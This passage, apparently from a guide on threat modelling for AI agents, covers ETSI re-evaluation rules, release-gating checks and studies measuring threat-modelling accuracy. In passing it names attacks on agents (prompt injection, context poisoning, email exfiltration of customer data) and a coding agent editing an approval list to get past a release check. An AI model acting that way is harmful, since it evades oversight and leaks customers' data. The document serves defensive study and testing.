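ETSI's provisions treat model changes inconsistently. Provision 5.2.3-3 requires ("shall") developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. Provision 5.4.1-2 only recommends ("should") that developers treat a major update of an AI system as a new version and test its security again, and the standard doesn't define "major". The safe course is to rerun the attack tests for every new model version, and most of them run automatically.

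The guide shows how small a relevant change can be. If a chatbot's developers switch on a feedback form, they should consider attacks through its text fields. If a fraud detection team adjusts its thresholds, it should check whether criminals could now avoid detection. Developers rarely think of either change as a security decision, so a team shouldn't rely on people remembering to check for new threats.

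The pipeline that already runs the acceptance tests can do much of the remembering:

```
current  = tools, permissions, model version,
           system prompt and sources of outside text
reviewed = the same list, saved when the team
           last approved the threat model

if current differs from reviewed:
    stop the release
    show each difference and the threats linked to it
if the last full review is over 6 months old:
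    stop the release
```

The script should build the "current" list from the real settings rather than from documentation. If somebody adds a calendar tool, the release stops, and the team has to decide whether an invitation could bring in hostile text or leak customers' data. The six-month limit, which is only an example, accounts for changes outside the system, such as a new kind of attack.

If the check stops a release for every small prompt edit, such as a corrected comma, developers will soon approve the differences without reading them. The team could let a second developer approve small prompt changes in a few minutes and keep the full review for everything else on the list. The check can also be bypassed if people can approve their own changes or a coding agent can edit the "reviewed" list, so neither should be possible.

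The pipeline also can't detect changes that never pass through it. An administrator may widen the agent's permissions on the mail server's settings page, or a supplier may replace the model behind a general name such as "latest". A nightly script can compare the live permissions with the approved list. The team can request a fixed model version by name if the supplier offers one. ETSI recommends that developers give operators versioned access and let them try changes in advance.

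ETSI extends the idea to whole audits in a January 2026 specification, Continuous Auditing-Based Conformity Assessment (CABCA). The method turns requirements into metrics with thresholds. Software continuously collects measurements and compares them with the thresholds, and the system can lose its conformity status as well as gain it. A company can use the method for self-assessment, assessment by an outside party or certification. ETSI announced it as a way to turn abstract legal requirements into processes that companies can verify and monitor continuously.

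For the allow-list, the metrics could be the share of hourly tests that the relay refused, which should be 100%, and the number of emails to addresses not on file, which should be zero. An auditor would then learn within hours, instead of months, about the weekend without the relay. But a metric for the container, such as the share of time that its network was off, would stay at 100% even while a customer's data left by email. Somebody has to choose metrics that cover the routes in the threat model, and choose them again when the routes change.

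## What studies have measured about threat modelling

Researchers have measured how many of the real threats people find through threat modelling, mostly in studies of students working on ordinary software. They know much less about whether finding those threats makes a system safer.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of the listed threats that are real. Recall is the share of the real threats that made it onto the list:

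- precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)
- recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

True positives (TP) are the real threats on the team's list, false positives (FP) are the listed threats that aren't real, and false negatives (FN) are the real threats that the team missed.

Suppose the booking platform's agent faces 20 threats. The team lists 12, and 9 of them are real. Its precision is 9/12, or 75%, and its recall is 9/20, or 45%.

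A team can easily raise either precision or recall at the expense of the other. For example, a team that lists only the theft of customer records has a precision of 100% but a recall of 5%. It might reach a recall of 100% by copying in every entry from every catalogue, but its developers would then have to sort through hundreds of irrelevant threats.

Low recall is usually the more dangerous problem, because nobody builds a control for a threat that isn't on the list. Recall is also harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the real threats. Researchers write a reference list and treat it as complete. If the booking platform had ten more threats that neither the researchers nor the team thought of, the team's true recall would be 9/30, or 30%, but the researchers would still report 45%.

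### Students using STRIDE

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students over three years. The students analysed a digital newspaper system used by journalists and subscribers. In the first two years, ten teams worked on a version with no security controls. They had lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home, and teams spent an average of 25 hours on the task.

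The average team found 21.1 correct threats, listed 4.9 incorrect ones and missed 38.7. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. Finding one correct threat took about 33 minutes, and writing the threats up took roughly as long as finding them.

Results varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours didn't find more correct threats. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed, so a team's belief that it has finished is poor evidence that its threat model is complete.

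Two of the three researchers separately judged which threats were correct, and they disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 they reviewed. But they counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in Microsoft's threat catalogue, so a team that found an attack missing from the catalogue would have scored lower on precision. That probably made little difference for the newspaper, but it could matter a lot for an AI agent, because the catalogue predates concerns about malicious text in a language model's memory.

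The recall figure also depends on a generous counting rule. If a team described eavesdropping on one data flow, it didn't have to repeat the threat for the others. If the researchers had required every combination of threat and diagram element, the average system would have had 214 threats, and 21.1 is about 10% of that.

In the third year, four teams first added login and access controls to the newspaper system and then analysed the result. Their diagrams had 47 elements on average instead of 14. Precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.31, similar to the earlier results, but only one researcher marked the work.

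These four teams also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE, which gives rare evidence of how threat modelling changes requirements. Beforehand, they assumed that users logged in, but no team defined what made a customer "authenticated". Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess credentials, sessions that expire and monitoring for repeated login attempts. Some of the new requirements were too specific and prescribed a design. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from STRIDE, because no team made a second attempt without it.

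### Does it matter how a team goes through the diagram?

Teams commonly apply STRIDE either to each element of the diagram or to each interaction between elements. On the booking platform, a team using the per-element version would examine the gateway on its own, while a team using the per-interaction version would examine a customer's email arriving at the gateway.

Mbaka and Tuma compared the two in their replication of an earlier experiment. They gave 45 master's students, nearly all working in pairs, about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system. The original experiment had 110 students in larger teams and allowed about four hours. The averages per team were:

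| | Correct threats | Incorrect threats | Precision | Correct threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, per element | 14.3 | 14.2 | 0.62 | 4.35 |
| Original, per interaction | 11.6 | 15 | 0.58 | 3.27 |
| Replication, per element | 5.33 | 11.25 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Replication, per interaction | 5.90 | 9.50 | 0.43 | 3.57 |

Precision here is the average of the teams' own scores, so it doesn't follow exactly from the first two columns.

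Neither experiment found a significant difference between the two versions in precision or speed. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the versions were equivalent, meaning that they differed by no more than 0.5 correct threats per hour and 5% in precision, but the data were too noisy to show that they were. One per-interaction team found ten correct threats in 55 minutes, and without that team the per-interaction average would drop from 3.57 correct threats per hour to 2.77. One per-element team had 63 incorrect threats. Some teams listed threat categories without describing an attack, and the researchers marked those entries as wrong.

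The original experiment measured recall, but the replication didn't, and later accounts of the original result conflict. Mbaka and Tuma write that recall differed significantly between the two versions, while Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, write that it didn't. Tuma is an author of the original paper and both later accounts. With so little evidence, a team may as well choose the version it prefers. The students mostly liked working per interaction and disliked working per element.

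Precision in the replication was low, about half of what Scandariato and colleagues measured, probably more because of the conditions than because of STRIDE. Scandariato's students had ten days and a project that counted heavily towards their grade, while the students in the replication had one class and passed just by taking part. A company that gives its developers a single rushed session is likely to get results closer to the replication's.

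### Professionals and the threats that matter

Counting threats gives a trivial one the same weight as a disastrous one. Tuma and colleagues also looked at threat priorities, and worked with seven industry experts instead of students. The experts analysed a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. After three hours of training, two teams each had six hours for the analysis.

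A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, which means finding the threats first and ranking them afterwards. A team of four used eSTRIDE, a variant in which the team marks the most valuable assets on the diagram and then looks only for threats to those. The results were:

| | STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Threats written down | 27 | 13 |
| Correct | 12 | 13 |
| Correct and high priority | 4 | 8 |
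| Incorrect | 0 | 0 |
| Too little information to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

Tuma and colleagues report a precision of 1 for both teams, but only because they left out the 15 threats that they couldn't judge. If those count as incorrect, the STRIDE team's precision falls to 12/27, or 44%. One of the 15 read "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." That may well be true, but it isn't specific enough for a programmer to write a rule from it or for a tester to check one. It seems fair for a team that wants controls to count such an entry as a failure.

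The researchers had no reference list of the app's threats and didn't calculate recall, but the two teams' results set an upper limit on it. The STRIDE team found 12 correct threats and the eSTRIDE team found 13, with six in common, so the app had at least 19 real threats. The STRIDE team therefore found at most 63% of them and the eSTRIDE team at most 68%. The eSTRIDE team found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and four more, so the STRIDE team found at most half of the high-priority threats.

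The overlap can even give a rough estimate of the total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation here gives:

estimated total = 12 × 13 ÷ 6 = 26 threats

The estimate assumes that the teams searched independently and that every threat was equally easy to find, but neither assumption is quite true. Obvious threats tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The eSTRIDE team also skipped unimportant threats on purpose, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. But the method needs no reference list, so any company can use it. Two people write down threats separately before the meeting and then compare their lists. If the lists barely overlap, both people have probably missed many threats.

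The results support starting from what the business most wants to protect, as MATRA does. But only one team used each method, the eSTRIDE team had an extra member, and some of the researchers had invented eSTRIDE. Tuma and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and suspect that some differences in how the teams worked came from the people rather than the methods.

### Help with judging a list

Once a list of threats exists, somebody has to remove the ones that aren't real. The developers in Díaz Ferreyra's study wanted tools for this sort of work, and a language model seems an obvious candidate.

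Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, designed an experiment to test whether diagrams or advice from a large language model help people judge whether security threats are real. The paper is a registered report, so they published the design before running the main experiment. In a pilot, 41 students each judged 20 threats to two common software tasks: updating code on GitHub and deploying a program on Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. Ten of the threats were real, and the researchers had made up the rest.

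This design avoids the usual problem with recall, because there is no unknown threat to miss. The table gives the pilot's averages, with precision and recall worked out from them:

| What the students had | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Fake threats accepted (of 10) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 70% | 74% |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 63% | 60% |
| Model's advice | 9.4 | 4.7 | 67% | 94% |
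| Diagram and model's advice | 8.1 | 7.4 | 52% | 81% |

Students who could ask ChatGPT-3.5 accepted more real threats but also more fake ones. Those who had both kinds of help accepted fake threats almost as often as real ones. Every student with access to the model took its first answer. ChatGPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so the percentages are out of date, but people may still take a model's first answer. The groups were small, and most of the students who used the model knew little about security.

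The pilot's differences mostly disappeared in the completed study, which Mbaka (2025) summarises in *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* under the title "Less is more". Extra material did not improve participants' results, and neither did adding more of it. Diagrams and the model's advice were equivalent. Participants found some of the text they already had, such as the description of the threat, more useful. If that holds for professionals, a team should describe each threat clearly before it collects more documents. Mbaka acknowledges that most of the experiments used students and that materials researchers write themselves may be biased.

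*Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result with 98 students in two countries. Some students had a data flow diagram as well as a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. The students considered the data flow diagram useful, but it didn't significantly improve their judgements.

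*How dataflow diagrams impact software security analysis* seems to contradict this. Its 24 participants answered security questions about an application, and their answers were 41% more correct when they had a data flow diagram with links from its parts to the source code. The results probably differ because the tasks were different. A written threat already includes the part of the system it concerns and how the attack works, so a diagram adds little, but a diagram helps people find their way around unfamiliar code.

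The links matter for audits too. Participants who said they had used them were 315% better at giving evidence for their answers. They chose whether to use the links, so they may just have been more careful, but the result fits the advice to connect each control to the code that enforces it.

None of these experiments shows that a team looking for threats can do without a diagram. In the experiments by Mbaka and colleagues, someone other than the participants had already found the threats.

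### Threat modelling in New York

Even a good list of threats is only useful if someone acts on it. *The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018) went further than the other studies towards measuring whether people do. The researchers introduced threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command, the city's main digital defence organisation, in a study with 25 practitioners.

The practitioners learned a method called Center of Gravity, which comes from nineteenth-century military strategy. As TechBeacon describes it, the analyst works through these steps:

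1. List the assets, services and tools that the organisation needs to achieve its objectives.
2. Choose the most critical asset as the centre of gravity.
3. Sort the rest into services that the centre provides and assets that it depends on.
4. Find the critical vulnerabilities that could make each asset fail.
5. Write an "actionable defense plan".

On the booking platform, the centre of gravity would probably be the production database. It provides bookings and payments, and it depends on the workstation that holds its password. The method leads quickly to the most important threats and ends with a plan for defending against them, whereas a STRIDE session can end with just a list. But the method might overlook threats such as the phishing emails to customers, which don't touch the database.

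Stevens and colleagues ran the study in six parts over 120 days. They surveyed the practitioners, taught them for an hour, surveyed them again, held individual sessions, followed up after 30 days and did a final analysis after 120. According to Tuma and colleagues, the practitioners produced very accurate results and still considered threat modelling useful at both follow-ups. That is encouraging after only an hour of teaching, especially as most of the Dutch practitioners interviewed in the other study did the exercise only once. Stevens and colleagues conclude that threat modelling can bring "valuable benefits" to an organisation.

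The study had no control group of similar people who carried on without the training, so any improvement over the 120 days could have other causes. News of an attack elsewhere might have prompted the same defences, or the practitioners might have worked harder because they knew that researchers were coming back. Setting aside an hour to think about security, without any method, might have helped just as much. The study also had too few participants to show whether Center of Gravity is better than STRIDE.

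Counting the attacks that a new defence has blocked wouldn't measure the effect of threat modelling. Suppose the booking platform's developers hold a threat modelling workshop and then install the mail relay, which refuses 40 forbidden emails over the next four months. This doesn't show that the workshop prevented 40 leaks, because one attacker may have tried 30 times, some of the emails may have been harmless mistakes by the agent, and the developers might have installed the relay anyway.

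A fairer test would train a randomly chosen half of the teams now and the other half four months later. Researchers could compare the defences that each half adopts in the meantime, and every team would still get the training. One organisation is probably too small for this, partly because colleagues talk to each other, but a large company with 60 development teams could do it.

### Software that writes the threat model

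Developers often describe their automated tools as accurate. Before believing an accuracy figure, a buyer should find out who decided the correct answers and whether anyone counted the threats the tool missed.

ASTRIDE, the tool that adds a seventh category for attacks on agents, uses three models that can read images. Each model proposes threats based on a diagram, and a fourth model combines their proposals. Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 examples, each with a diagram, its threats and suggested safeguards. Software generated these examples, including the answers treated as correct, although the paper at one point calls them "expert-annotated".

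The researchers set aside about 200 examples, a sixth of the total, for testing, but they don't report precision or recall. They show how the models' errors fell during training and point out signs of overfitting, meaning that a model has partly memorised its training examples and will do worse on new ones. The rest of the evidence is sample outputs. For one agent design, a model's output listed only prompt injection before training, and afterwards it also listed context poisoning and unsafe tool use.

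The results don't support Bandara and colleagues' conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification". Nobody counted how many threats the design really had, so naming three instead of one doesn't show better accuracy. The three are also typical of ASTRIDE's seventh category, and a program that gave the same three answers for every agent would have done just as well on this example without looking at the diagram. ASTRIDE may still be useful as a source of suggestions.

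In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight language models in 52 configurations on threats to 5G mobile networks. They varied the size of the model, the wording of the prompt, whether the model had extra training on telecommunications or security, and whether it always picked the most likely next fragment of text or chose partly at random. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and the researchers consider none of the gains sufficient for reliable threat modelling. Some outputs weren't valid answers.

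The models sorted threats into STRIDE's categories, which is a much narrower skill than finding threats. A model could sort every threat correctly and still miss most of the threats in a real design. The score also depends on who wrote the answer key, because the categories overlap. If a threat fits two categories and a model names only one, the key determines whether that answer counts as correct. The results apply only to the models tested, several of them small and specialised, so they don't show what the strongest current models can do.

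A generated threat can also be correct and still not help the developer who reads it. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, examines this question of usefulness. One practical measure would be the share of generated threats that a developer can turn into a test without asking anyone for more information. For example, a developer could write a test for "A customer's email makes the agent send other customers' records to that customer", but would need more information to test "The phone can be hacked".

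Some evaluations automatically mark a generated threat by comparing its wording with that of a reference answer, which also risks giving a wrong answer a high score. For example, "The relay accepts addresses that are not on file" describes a weakness, but removing "not" leaves an almost identical sentence that does not describe one.

In a more convincing test, testers with no connection to the tool could hide 20 weaknesses in the booking platform's design, such as two gateways that each keep their own count of cancellations. The tool's recall would be the share of these it found. The testers could then fix all 20 and run the tool again to see how many it still reported. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, but the testers would know what was there to find. Hossain's trial on a single login story, described earlier, had no such check.

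### From threats found to incidents avoided

The studies measure different stages of the path from a threat to a safer system, and the evidence gets weaker at each stage:

| What somebody measured | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threats found | Scandariato and colleagues, Mbaka and Tuma and Tuma and colleagues | Mostly students, no AI agents, and only one of the three measured recall |
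| Controls adopted | Stevens and colleagues | One organisation and no control group |
| Controls enforced | Benchmarks of defences such as Progent and ROPE | The researchers started from a set of attacks, not from a team's threat model |
| Audits passed | None of these studies | A system can pass an audit and still be insecure |
| Incidents avoided | Practitioners' own accounts, such as the Dutch purchase where new requirements stopped a ransomware attack | Nobody knows what would have happened otherwise |

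None of these studies follows an agent's threat model through to controls that software enforces and an auditor has checked. The case for the whole process therefore rests on reasoning about each step and separate evidence about some of them. That reasoning seems sound, since a team can hardly limit an agent's access to customer records without first noticing that the agent has it. But nobody yet knows how much safer the whole process makes an agent, or whether a standard set of controls would do nearly as well for less work.

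Measuring avoided incidents directly would take a very large study, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose a team without threat modelling has one serious incident every five years, and threat modelling halves that. Over one year, the expected numbers are 0.2 and 0.1 incidents per team. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about this many teams in each group:

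n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 + 0.1) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 235

Few researchers could recruit 470 teams and persuade half of them to go without threat modelling for a year.

Enforcement is much easier to measure. Researchers could ask 20 teams with similar agents to build their controls from a threat model and another 20 to build them from a standard checklist. Independent testers would then take the agent's place and send any tool calls they liked, as an attacker who controlled the model's output could. The study would count how many serious harms, such as leaking another customer's records, the testers could still cause. The testers should choose those harms before they see either group's work, because otherwise a threat that both groups had missed would never be counted.
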